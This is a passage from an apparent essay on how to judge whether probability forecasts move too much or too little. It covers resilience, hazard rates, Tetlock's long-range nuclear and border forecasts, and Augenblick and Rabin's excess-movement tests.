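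A forecast may also be stable because the forecaster is stubborn. Savage pointed out to Popper that a person who gives an unfamiliar coin a 1/4 chance of two heads in a row, a 1/8 chance of three and so on will never learn from the tosses. Her 50% is as stable as the one based on 10,000 tosses, but no evidence supports it. A strong starting opinion can be reasonable, though. The philosopher Amanda Askell, quoted in *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities*, notes that someone in a world where very biased coins are rare can have a resilient 50% for a coin she has never tested. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, quoted in the same collection, we have almost no evidence about whether an even number of people were born in 1984, but our probability should clearly be very close to 50%. Ordinary news about births would not change it, but an exact count would settle the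 question.

For any probability short of certainty, some possible evidence would change it. Schwarz points out that even a resilient 50% for a coin toss is resilient only to facts like the weather and the time of day, and would change if we knew the exact initial conditions of the toss. A reader's comment under *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* lists several kinds of evidence a forecaster might mean, including what she will in fact learn, what she could work out by thinking hard, and what a superforecaster would say in her place. A forecast might be very stable against the first kind and not at all stable against the others, so a forecaster's claim that her forecast is resilient is incomplete until she says which evidence she means.

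More evidence can even make a probability less stable. Peden describes an urn with 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, which gives a 10% chance of drawing blue. We then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is between 20% and 100%. We know more than before, but a look at the top layer could now change our probability a lot. Keynes assumed that relevant evidence always adds weight, and Peden rejects that assumption because of cases like this one.

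A steady forecast is informative only when news arrives that would have moved someone who knew less. If two coins each land heads four times in public and a forecaster stays at 50% for one of them, she has probably seen many earlier tosses of that coin, or she is stubborn. If neither coin is tossed, her steadiness is not evidence of prior knowledge or stubbornness.

An outsider needs the forecaster's reasons to rule out stubbornness as the explanation for a stable forecast. Her best estimate is the number that minimises her expected error given what she knows, its resilience is how little she expects it to change, and its legibility is how easily other people can follow her reasoning. Someone who tossed a coin 10,000 times in private and kept no record has a resilient estimate with poor legibility, and other people may reasonably give it less weight than she does. A forecast based on little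 evidence can still be legible, like the 50% for the untested coin. Critics who call a probability "unknowable" may mean only that it is likely to change or that they can't see where it came from, and the forecaster can still have a best estimate in either case.

### Events that happen only once

A coin has a fixed bias, and the forecaster learns more about it with every toss. But the events that people most want to forecast usually happen once or not at all. A reader of the EA Forum entry made this complaint about its coin example and asked for a good example of a one-off event.

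A forecaster gives each of two countries a 50% chance of passing a law to license AI developers this year. In the first country, she has spoken to every legislator, found them evenly split and learned that the chair will break the tie by drawing lots. She hasn't researched the second country at all. An hour's reading could easily move her second forecast to 20% or 80%, but it would leave the first unchanged. The first forecast is therefore more resilient, even though neither vote belongs to a long series. The definition of resilience requires only a probability and some further evidence, so it applies to single events as well as to repeated events like coin tosses.

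The number of past tosses and a uniform prior are enough to calculate how far the next toss will move the forecast for the coin, but for the law the forecaster has to estimate how far new evidence will move it, and she may be wrong. Some measures of weight are even harder to apply to single events. Peden defends one by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which replaces the single probability with a range and defines weight as one minus the width of that range. A coin of unknown bias has a range of 0% to 100% and a weight of 0. After 1,500 heads in 3,000 tosses, the range might be 47% to 53%, with a weight of 0.94. Kyburg's ranges come from known frequencies in groups of similar cases. If an event has no such group, the forecaster can't narrow its range, however much else she learns about it.

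The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives separate judgements of probability and confidence even for single events. Hill cites its statement that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The panel attached "medium confidence" to this statement. Because the statement is either true or false, the probability can't be a long-run frequency. Unlike Lewis's format, "medium confidence" doesn't specify how far the probability might move or what evidence would move it.

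A forecaster of distant events also has to allow for kinds of evidence she hasn't imagined. When the evidence is a coin toss, she can work out in advance how she would respond to heads or to tails. But Nate Soares, quoted in *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities*, points out that a person with limited reasoning ability cannot consider every hypothesis. She may give an event a 50% chance today and expect to hold a very different probability in 35 years, after surprises she can't now describe. Her 50% may be resilient to everything she expects to read this year but have little resilience over the full 35 years.

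## Stability that comes from missing information

A resilient forecast is stable because further evidence would hardly change it. A forecast can also be stable because the forecaster receives no evidence, or ignores the evidence she receives. On a chart, such a forecast looks as stable as one based on ten thousand coin tosses.

### Why an inaccurate forecast may not move

Sometimes a forecaster can learn almost nothing useful about an event until shortly before it happens. Suppose someone asks her in January whether it will rain in a certain city on 1 December, and it has rained there on that date in 35% of past years. She says 35%, and she should keep saying it until late November. As Tetlock and colleagues note, tiny errors in the measurements fed into a weather simulation make it inaccurate within weeks, so the weather in March is almost no help in predicting December's. Her forecast is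 steady for ten months and her reasoning is faultless, but her expected Brier score is about 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%.

In other cases there is plenty of news and people don't revise. In *Inattentive Professional Forecasters*, Le Bihan and Andrade (2010) estimated from individual answers to the European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters that about 20% of them ignore the new information released each quarter. In the version published later under the same title, Andrade and Le Bihan (2013) added that the forecasters' errors are predictable. If a new random fifth of the panel missed the news each quarter, the harm would be small. News that should move the average by 10 points would move it by 8 in the first quarter and by 9.6 by the end of the second.

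The survey's respondents are professional forecasters who are prompted regularly, whereas anyone can enter forecasts on the website Metaculus. Metaculus publishes a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, one forecaster admits that he is slow to revise, especially on subjects he rarely follows, and that he catches up when a question reaches the front page. A question about 2050 may not reach the front page for years. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that resubmits a user's old forecast with a new date. Without something like it, an outsider can't tell whether a user checked an unchanged forecast yesterday or last thought about it three years ago.

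Evidence may also exist but be secret. Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and in 1988 Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was to declare them. If its government had secretly decided to do so in two years' time, the few people who knew would have put the probability at nearly 100%. Everyone else might have stayed at 5% until the announcement, reasoning soundly but being badly wrong for two years.

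A group's average forecast can stay the same while its members' forecasts change. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters, here called Fay and George, who in 1997 both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. Fay thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survived, a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons. George put these chances at 90% and 20%, respectively.

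Now suppose other countries offer the regime aid in return for limits on its weapons programme. Fay and George both halve the chance that a surviving regime gets the bomb, to 45% and 10%. Because of the aid, Fay also raises the regime's chance of surviving to 60%, while George leaves it at 90%. Fay's forecast rises to 0.6 × 0.45 = 27% and George's falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Their average is still 18%, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the offer made no difference. Medians can hide even larger changes. If five forecasters at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% move to 1%, 5%, 30%, 90% and 95%, the median remains at 30%.

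Finally, a question may be so vague that no event clearly bears on it. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. A forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of collapse by 2050 need not revise after a disputed election or a default on the national debt, because either may or may not count as part of a collapse. Metaculus prefers to ask what the country's score will be in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. A question that looks precise can also be too vague. Forecasters were asked whether Russia would order a general mobilization by January 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the wording did not properly cover, and the question ended without a yes or a no.

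### Events that could happen in any year

Many of the events that people most want to forecast have no fixed date. A war or a coup may come in any year or not at all. For these events it helps to think in terms of the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is *h* every year, the event stays away for *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)ᵀ, so the chance that it happens within *T* years is

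1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who add up the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

If an event has a hazard of 2% a year and a deadline 20 years away, the right starting probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33.2%, and a sound forecaster's expected movement is 0.332 × 0.668, or about 0.22. The table shows her forecast over time as long as the event has not happened. The last column gives the movement the event would add if it happened in the following year.

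| Years passed | Forecast | Movement so far | Movement added if the event comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 26.1% | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 9.6% | 0.004 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.006 | – |

Her forecast falls by between 1.4 and 2 points a year, and squaring such small changes leaves almost nothing. In two thirds of cases the event never comes, and her total movement is then about 0.006, a fortieth of what she expected at the start. She was still right to expect 0.22. In the other third of cases the movement averages 0.66, nearly all of it from a single jump, and

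(0.668 × 0.006) + (0.332 × 0.66) ≈ 0.22.

A sound forecaster will therefore usually produce a calm record. The passing of time justifies the steady fall in the forecast, though people sometimes take it for a fault. But a forecaster with the wrong hazard will produce a very similar record. The next table gives the figures for four forecasters who assume different hazards for a deadline 20 years away.

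| Yearly hazard | Starting probability | Expected movement | Movement if nothing happens | Chance that nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 96% |
| 1% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.002 | 82% |
| 2% | 33% | 0.22 | 0.006 | 67% |
| 5% | 64% | 0.23 | 0.022 | 36% |

Suppose the true hazard is 2%, but one forecaster believes it is 1%. If the event never occurs, her forecast falls from 18% to zero, while the forecast of someone who uses the correct hazard falls from 33% to zero. Both fall gradually, with no kink or jump that would reveal her mistake.

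Even the outcome does little to show which forecast was right. Twenty calm years had an 82% chance of occurring if the annual hazard was 1% and a 67% chance if it was 2%. An observer who had thought the two hazards equally likely should now give 55% to the lower one. The wrong forecaster also gets the better Brier score, with 0.03 for her starting forecast against 0.11 for the sound one.

A flat forecast would be more suspicious than a falling one. If the forecaster still says 33% after ten years without the event, she is implying a hazard of 4% a year for the remaining ten, twice her original 2%. If she still says it with four years left, she is implying almost 10% a year. She may have a good reason, such as growing tension between two countries, but she may also have stopped paying attention. This applies only when the deadline is fixed. If someone asks her every year about "the next 20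 years", the deadline moves forward each time, and she should keep answering 33% as long as she thinks the hazard is unchanged.

### Why one stream cannot have too little movement

The politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe is the reverse of a hazard example, because his chance of winning rises slowly as days pass without one. In Augenblick and Rabin's general version, *T* days remain and the chance of a gaffe on each day is *φ*, so he wins with probability (1 − *φ*)ᵀ. They set *φ* so that this probability is exactly 1/2.

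In half of these campaigns he makes no gaffe, and the forecast climbs from 50% to 100%. With *k* days left, a quiet day raises it by *φ*(1 − *φ*)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the squares of these steps gives a movement of

¾ × *φ*/(2 − *φ*).

If a campaign lasts 10 days, *φ* is 6.7% and the movement in a gaffe-free campaign is 0.026. That movement falls to 0.0026 for 100 days and 0.00026 for 1,000 days, while the expected movement stays at 0.25. We can make the gaffe-free movement as small as we like by lengthening the campaign, and half of all campaigns will still be free of gaffes.

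Augenblick and Rabin conclude that a sound forecaster can move very little from any starting probability *p*. For any movement threshold, however small, news could arrive in such a way that the forecaster's total movement stays below it with a probability as close as you like to *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. For a forecast that starts at 33%, that is 67%. Statistical tests usually reject a hypothesis only if the observed result would be unlikely under it, with a chance of 5%, for example. Here the chance can always be close to 50% or higher, so too little movement in a single stream is not enough to reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is sound, even if the movement is almost zero.

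If total movement averages *p*(1 − *p*), very large totals can't be common, because there are no negative totals to offset them, but very small totals can be, because a few large jumps are enough to bring the average up.

This result assumes that we know nothing about how the news arrives, and an observer who does know can sometimes conclude more. Augenblick and Rabin also describe a race in which two candidates take turns to risk a gaffe, and the first to make one loses. If the chance of a gaffe is 1/4 at each turn and the campaign is long, the candidate whose turn it is has a 3/7 chance of winning (43%). If he avoids a gaffe, his chance rises to 4/7 (57%). A sound forecast therefore swings by 14 points at every turn until someone makes a gaffe. An observer who knew these rules could tell that a forecaster who stayed at 50% was making a mistake.

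Looking at many questions together can also reveal too little movement. For 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that a sound forecaster's total will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. For 20 questions, their method gives an upper limit of 16.2 but no lower limit. They note that these limits are very cautious because they allow for the worst possible pattern of news. Someone who assumes a constant hazard needs fewer questions and doesn't have to measure movement. If a forecaster gives each of eight independent events a 33% chance and none of them happens, that result had only a 4% chance by her own figures.

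Events that happen at most once can't be put in groups of eight. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11%, and the other 23 forecasters gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists had better Brier scores (0.02 against 0.07). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had worse scores on the 10-year and 25-year forecasts combined (0.85 against 0.73).

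The researchers comment that we will never know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would be 28%. The specialists' average of 11% implies a risk of about 0.5% a year, so the absence of a war does not rule out a risk ten times as high as they thought. More years of steady forecasts from the same people would not have settled the matter, because at either level of risk, the forecasts would be expected to decline slowly until the day of the war.

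### Forecasts of slow change over decades

Tetlock and colleagues mostly asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would move. They aimed for a set of cases in which between 5% and 25% would change over 25 years. For each country or border, the forecasters gave the chance of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years, in steps of 10%. They spent about a minute on each country.

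The nuclear questions covered 21 candidates in 1988 and 21 in 1997, many of them on both lists. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Since Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, 5 of the 42 questions (12%) had a positive answer after 25 years, compared with 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

One of the benchmarks was a rule that gives every case a 0% chance of change at every horizon, so its forecasts have no volatility. The table compares its Brier scores with those of the specialists and the generalists.

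| Subject and horizon | "No change" | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the nuclear forecasts, the rule did as well as the specialists and slightly better than the generalists at five years, but by 25 years its error was more than twice the specialists'. When a subject changes slowly, a forecaster who knows only that change is rare can keep up with the experts for years.

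Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen case of change had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case of no change. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. On nuclear questions, the specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

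Knowledge of some subjects can evidently stay useful for decades, and commentators on the study suggested why nuclear weapons were one of them. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that the causes are regular. A country needs the technical means to build a bomb and leaders who want one, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that the subject's technical nature gave specialists their advantage over well-informed outsiders.

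The evidence is thin, though. The five positive answers on nuclear weapons came from only three countries. The scale had no options between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attributed the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also extended their curves beyond 25 years and found that border forecasts would do no better than a constant 50% soon after the 50-year mark, but each curve is based on only three horizons.

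### How to tell ignorance from knowledge

As with the two coins, an outsider learns most from a steady forecast when relevant news arrives. India's nuclear tests in 1998 gave Pakistan a strong reason to carry out its own, so anyone forecasting Pakistan's nuclear status should have reconsidered. A forecaster who stayed at 50% between the two sets of tests was probably not following the subject. One who was already at 95%, because she expected India to test and Pakistan to respond, had little to revise. The same check applies to panels of AI experts whose forecasts have moved little, provided there was news that should have moved them.

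An outsider can also compare the forecaster's answers to related questions, without waiting for any news. Someone who knew only that about one candidate in eight would become a declared nuclear power would have given every candidate 12%. The specialists' average forecasts for 25 years ran from 1% for Taiwan to 75% for India, and the generalists' from 5% for Germany to 54% for India. Such differences suggest that people have thought about the individual cases, though their conclusions may be wrong. The specialists gave Iran 52%, higher than the generalists' 46%, but Iran had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022.

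Comparing a forecaster's probabilities for different deadlines can also show whether she has taken the length of time into account. If the annual risk of an event is constant, a forecaster who gives it a 20% chance within 5 years should give it 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasts rose with the horizon, by an average of 4 points from 5 to 10 years and 8 points from 10 to 25. But most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. The proliferation specialists, who were also the more accurate group, came closest to the increases it implies. A forecaster who gives the same probability for 5 years and for 25 has probably not thought about the extra 20 years, though she may have a reason to think that the event will happen soon or not at all.

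Whether the forecaster expected to move also matters. The one who believed in a 2% hazard could have announced at the start that she would be at 26% after five quiet years and at 18% after ten. If she does end up there, her tiny movement doesn't count against her. She can also say in advance how news would change her forecast. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Poast argued that policymakers would learn far more from hearing what would raise or lower a 30% chance of Iran going nuclear than from the 30% itself. Suppose a forecaster says she would drop to 20% if the United States lifted its harshest sanctions and rise to 45% if it threatened an attack. If neither happens, staying at 30% is consistent with what she said. If the sanctions are lifted and she is still at 30% a year later, she should be able to name the other news that kept her there.

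## Tests for a forecast that moves too much or too predictably

For a sound forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, whatever news she receives. Some common mistakes break this equality, and others make her next revision predictable. An outsider can therefore detect errors from the forecasts alone, without knowing her evidence or how she should have read it. But most of the tests need many forecasts of many events.

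### Four mistakes in reading the news

Bayesian revision is easiest to follow in odds. A forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4. Suppose a poll is right 80% of the time, so a favourable result is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. A favourable poll multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the forecast to 50%. An unfavourable poll divides them by 4, which lowers it to 5.9%.

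Augenblick and Rabin model four mistakes by raising one of these numbers to a power. A forecaster can give too little or too much weight to her prior (the probability she held before the news) or to the news itself. The table uses a power of 1/2 for too little weight and 2 for too much. A forecaster who correctly starts at 20% has a 32% chance of seeing a favourable poll, and the last two columns use that chance.

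| Forecaster | After a favourable poll | After an unfavourable poll | Average new forecast | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 5.9% | 20% | 0 |
| Neglects her prior | 67% | 11% | 29% | +0.053 |
| Overreacts to the poll | 80% | 1.5% | 27% | +0.040 |
| Clings to her prior | 20% | 1.5% | 7% | −0.075 |
| Underreacts to the poll | 33% | 11% | 18% | −0.011 |

Drift towards 50% shows up as positive excess movement. Someone who neglects her prior behaves as if she had started nearer to 50%, so her forecast is too high after either poll. The overreactor overshoots in both directions, but by 30 points after the poll that contradicts her and only about 4 after the one that confirms her, so her average forecast also moves towards 50%.

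Neglecting the prior causes the most excess movement over a long stream of signals, because the forecaster discards part of what she knew at every revision. Augenblick and Rabin simulated streams of 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, followed by the outcome. A forecaster who slightly neglected her prior, raising its odds to the power 0.95, moved 14% more than her uncertainty fell. At a power of 0.75, she moved 144% more. Exaggerating each signal with a power of 1.25 led to only 27% more movement than the fall in uncertainty.

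The mistakes also affect confidence differently. As signals accumulate, a person who neglects her prior and an overreactor both move more than a Bayesian, but the first ends up less certain than a Bayesian and the second ends up too certain. Someone who clings strongly enough to her prior will follow her first signal whatever comes later. Her forecasts look stable and confident, but if the outcome goes against her, she makes one very large jump at settlement. Because of those jumps, her average movement over whole streams can exceed a Bayesian's, so an observer who looks only at the years before settlement may misjudge her.

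### Weak news and strong news

Laboratory studies usually find that people react too little to news, while share prices often seem to react too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute much of this difference to the strength of the news. People often know which direction news should move their beliefs, but not how far. If they assume the news is moderately strong, they will overreact when it is weak and underreact when it is strong.

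They tested this with 500 people recruited online. A computer chose a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability, then showed the participant the suit of one card from it. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had the same percentage of diamonds as the first had of spades. If 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck were spades, seeing a spade should raise the probability of green from 50% to 55%. The correct probability for the likelier deck ranged from 50.5% to about 95%. In earlier studies of this kind, no card (or its equivalent) justified an answer below 60%.

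On a log-odds scale, participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers implies that people say about 56.5% when they should say 55%, and about 88% when they should say 95%. It switches from overreaction to underreaction where the correct answer is 64%. A dislike of answering "50%" doesn't explain the result, because 96% of the participants who saw an uninformative card gave that answer.

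The pattern held for another 500 people when the prior was 1/4 or 1/3. It also held for 500 basketball fans who estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. In an earlier version of the work (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023), people could also buy cards before guessing. Most bought at least one card even when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few of the strongest ones.

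Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, show a similar pattern. Their prices imply probabilities for the index's future level. Augenblick and colleagues found that months before an option expired, these probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty fell very little. In the last two weeks before expiry, movement was no greater than the fall in uncertainty.

Most news about an event decades away is weak, so these results suggest that long-range forecasts will tend to move too much. This extrapolates from months to decades and assumes that forecasters notice the news and know which way it points. Under the same theory, they will react too little if they are unsure of its direction. The form of the question may also matter. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when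 they judged the underlying state and overreacted when they forecast what would happen next. In the model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), limited attention leads people to overreact when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, as they usually are in long-range forecasting.

### How much movement a single stream can show

A single forecast stream can move so much that chance is an unlikely explanation. If a sound forecaster starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25. The chance of a movement of 5 or more is then at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the expected movement above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

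This argument uses only the average movement. Augenblick and Rabin reduce the 5% threshold from 5 to 2.69 by also limiting how widely the movement can vary, and a longer proof reduces it to about 2.07. Their numerical searches suggest that the lowest threshold that holds for every pattern of news is about 1.31, but they have not proved this. The table shows how many changes of a given size it takes to reach each threshold.

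| Threshold | Changes of 10 points | Changes of 20 points | Changes of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 125 | 32 |
| 2.69 | 269 | 68 | 17 |
| 2.07 | 207 | 52 | 13 |
| 1.31 | 131 | 33 | 9 |

A forecaster who swung between 40% and 60% every quarter would need 13 years to reach a movement of 2.07. Most people would stop listening to her long before then, perhaps rightly, but they could not yet justify it by this test. The forecaster in the licensing example started at 20% and had a movement of 0.275, far below her threshold of 3.2 (0.16 divided by 0.05).

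The thresholds are high because they must allow for news arriving in any way. An observer who knows more about how it arrives can use a lower threshold. If the news comes as a long series of signals that are each right 75% of the time, only about 5% of sound forecast streams move by more than 0.65, which takes 17 changes of 20 points. But observers rarely know this much about how news will arrive on a question such as when AI will reach a certain ability.

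The outcome of a question can reveal more about a forecaster than all the movement before it. When a sound forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, it happens at most 5% of the time. If the event does happen, that single change counts against the forecaster as much as 125 swings of 20 points do by the simplest argument. The advantage of the movement test is that it can be applied before the question is settled, because a forecast's total movement never goes down.

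### Averaging over many streams

With many streams, an outsider can use a standard statistical test. For each revision from *p* to *p*′, she calculates the excess movement, (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). She averages these values and divides the average by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of their number. Suppose 400 revisions have an average excess of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/20 = 0.005, so the average is two standard errors above zero. A sound forecaster's average would be at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

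Augenblick and Rabin suggest also reporting total movement divided by the total fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justifies, whether they are daily or yearly. The ratio can be used even when the series of forecasts start at different probabilities, cover different subjects and concern questions that have not yet been resolved.

The test can wrongly find that a sound forecaster moves too little when all the movements are tiny. In a long campaign without a gaffe, a politician's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100% in perhaps a thousand small steps. Each step has a slightly negative excess, and the steps are so similar that the standard error is tiny. The result therefore looks highly significant, but only because the sample doesn't contain the rare gaffe that would have balanced the small steps. Augenblick and Rabin advise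 using the test only when the movement across all streams adds up to at least 3. Twelve settled questions that began at 50% would reach this on average. If the questions are unsettled and each has only 0.02 of movement so far, 150 are needed.

Even above that level, the test can reject sound forecasters too often. In a simulation where each signal was right 95% of the time, it rejected them in 15% of samples of 30 streams, rather than the intended 5%. With samples of 100 streams, the rate was 5%.

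The streams also have to be independent, or the standard error has to account for the correlation between them. If a forecaster revises their answers to 20 questions about AI because of one surprising model, those revisions are closer to one observation than to 20.

Random error in the reported numbers also adds movement. If each report differs from the forecaster's real opinion by a random amount with variance *σ*², each revision adds 2*σ*² of excess movement on average. Augenblick and Rabin found the effect small in streams of 20 forecasts, but it grows with the number of revisions. An error with a standard deviation of 5 points adds 0.005 per revision, or 0.6 over ten years of monthly forecasts. That is more than twice the movement a sound forecaster should expect from a start of 50%. The error is harmless if it comes from slips in recording an opinion, but if the opinion itself wanders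 by 5 points from month to month, the test should detect it. Rounding has small and erratic effects unless it is coarse. In one simulation, rounding to the nearest 10% raised the ratio to 1.09.

Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable. The factor (2*p* − 1) is zero at 50%, so revisions that start there don't affect the result, even if the forecaster always moves from 50% to 75%. Overreaction to early, weak news can also cancel out underreaction to later, stronger news. Someone who reasons well from a mistaken view of the world may pass easily too.

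### Looking for patterns in the revisions

Another test is whether earlier revisions predict later ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if they use all the information in earlier forecasts of the same event. The errors and later revisions of such forecasts should both be uncorrelated with past revisions.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, explain why past revisions shouldn't predict later ones. The error in a forecast at any date equals the sum of all the revisions still to come, including the last change to the outcome. If past revisions could predict that error, the forecaster should already have corrected it. One period before settlement, only one revision remains, so past revisions can't predict it. Two periods before, the error is the sum of two revisions. Since the last one is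 unpredictable, the one before it must be too. The same argument applies back to the first revision.

An outsider can therefore compare each forecast's error with the revisions that came before it, which requires the outcome, or compare each revision with the previous one, which doesn't. Suppose news arrives that should raise a forecast from 40% to 56%, but the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each quarter, giving 48%, 52%, 54% and then 55%. Her revisions are 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, so after the first one anybody could predict the direction of the rest. A sound forecaster would have moved to 56% at once. Bakhshi and colleagues illustrate this with a chart in which the rational forecasts follow a spiky path to the outcome and the inefficient ones follow a smooth path.

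Nordhaus found this kind of smoothness in economic and energy forecasts, where 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier suggested that forecasters dislike how large, rapid changes look. But a group's average forecast can also be smooth because some members miss the news each quarter, as in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters.

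A single event offers few revisions to test, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered pooling the revisions from several events to make the test more powerful. Pooling also makes the test less sensitive to a single late shock, which, as Bakhshi and colleagues point out, can leave every earlier forecast of an event too high or too low through no fault of the forecaster.

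The related variance-ratio test compares the movement in all the forecasts with the movement in every second forecast. For a sound forecaster, the two are equal on average. The slow forecaster's four revisions have a total movement of 0.0085. Her starting point, second forecast and fourth forecast alone give changes of 12 and 3 points, a total movement of 0.0153. Dividing the second total by the first gives 1.8, which is above 1 because her revisions tend to continue in the same direction. If she had kept overshooting and then correcting herself, the ratio would have been below 1.

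Augenblick and Rabin simulated several of these tests on samples of 100 streams, each with signals that were right 75% of the time. The table shows how often each test detected a problem. The last column is for a test of whether the average change is zero.

| Forecaster (power applied) | Excess movement | Correlation with the previous revision | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 5% | 5% |
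| Neglects her prior (0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Overreacts to signals (1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Clings to her prior (1.2) | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Underreacts to signals (0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The excess movement test did best on the four mistakes it was designed around, but with ten streams instead of 100, it caught the overreacting forecaster only 10% of the time. It also missed a wrong starting probability, which the crudest test detected in half of the samples. The correlation test would probably do better against a forecaster who overreacts and corrects herself one period later, but the analyst has to choose the right period length and adjust for smaller revisions near 0% and 100%. Without the adjustment for smaller revisions, the test wrongly rejected sound forecasters in 67% of the simulations.

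### Forecasts of a quantity or a date

Many forecasts give probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as each year in which a technology might arrive. Foster and Stine turn such a forecast into a single probability by choosing a threshold, such as 2040, and tracking the probability that the technology arrives by then. If the forecaster is sound, this probability must be a martingale, which they call a threshold martingale, although her median year need not be one. If 2040 is her median at the start, the probability begins at 50% and its expected movement is 0.25.

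They suggest three checks on a collection of these streams. A plot of later probabilities against earlier ones should cluster around the line where the two are equal. A regression of the revisions on earlier probabilities should have coefficients of zero. Total movement should, on average, equal the starting uncertainty. In their experience, forecasts that fail the last check more often move too much than too little. They also provide a filter that reduces excess movement and makes the forecasts more accurate on average, without rebuilding the model.

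Tracking a single threshold misses changes in the rest of the forecast. A forecaster could keep her probability of the event happening by 2040 at 50% while moving the other 50% from the 2040s to the 2090s. Tracking several thresholds could reveal the shift, but their probabilities would be closely related and so would not count as separate evidence.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, provide the first test of whole probability distributions that a forecaster repeatedly revises for the same event. They argue that one can assess Nordhaus's conditions but not formally test them without further assumptions about the revisions. Their own method doesn't need such assumptions.

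A standard check on forecasts of a quantity is whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes over many questions should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The martingale property allows a similar check between one forecast and the next. An evaluator draws a year at random from the forecaster's new distribution and finds its percentile in her old one. If her revisions are sound, every percentile is equally likely. If the percentiles pile up at both ends over many questions, her revisions are too large for the uncertainty she had stated. If they pile up at one end, her forecasts are drifting in a predictable direction.

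Successive forecasts can be compared before the outcome is known, but the comparison can then show only whether they are consistent with each other. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that the sequence is calibrated only if the last forecast is also calibrated against the outcome. Like the other tests, this one needs a collection of events. A forecaster who revised one forecast of when AI will reach a certain ability every year would produce ten percentiles in ten years.

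### Does steady drift show poor reasoning?

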